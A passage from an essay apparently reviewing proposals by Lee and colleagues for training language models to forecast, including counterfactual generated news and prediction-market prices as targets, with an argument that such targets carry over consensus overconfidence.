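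They address that problem by using older events that models remember poorly. They cite Wen and colleagues, who trained a model on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would perform better. It was right on 77 percent of pairs from after its cutoff, while untrained systems did no better than chance. Obscure economic forecasts could serve the same purpose, because they would cover earlier recessions and are the failures a model is most likely to have missed. Lee and colleagues call it an open question whether such training improves forecasting in general.

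They also suggest having a language model write news articles in which an event turned out the other way, such as a failed rocket launch instead of a successful one, and having the model in training forecast from them. This could produce any number of failed forecasts. To keep the invented events realistic, however, they would match each outcome's frequency to the probability a model gave it at the time. If that model gave a surge in inflation a 7 percent chance, only about 7 percent of the invented histories would contain one, and the training data would reproduce the overconfidence it was meant to correct.

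For rare events, Lee and colleagues recommend using prediction-market prices as training targets alongside outcomes. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30 percent and the market price implies 40 percent. The market is 10 points off, while the outcome, which can only be 0 or 100 percent, is 30 or 70 points off. With N similar independent events, the typical error of the average outcome is √(0.3 × 0.7/N), which doesn't fall to 10 points until N reaches 21. For events as rare as presidential elections, the market price is therefore the better training target.

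The argument is sound when the market's errors are random. In a refuted consensus, the errors are all in the same direction, so averaging more prices doesn't remove them, and a model trained on the prices learns the consensus. Lee and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they note that a model trained only on market prices would struggle to do better than the market.

Training on both market prices and outcomes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One method, from Halawi and colleagues in 2024, accepts any forecast between the market's figure and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If a market had given inflation above 4 percent a 7 percent chance in early 2021, the accepted range would have been 7 to 22 percent. A model trained on that target would still predict low inflation, though with less confidence than the market.
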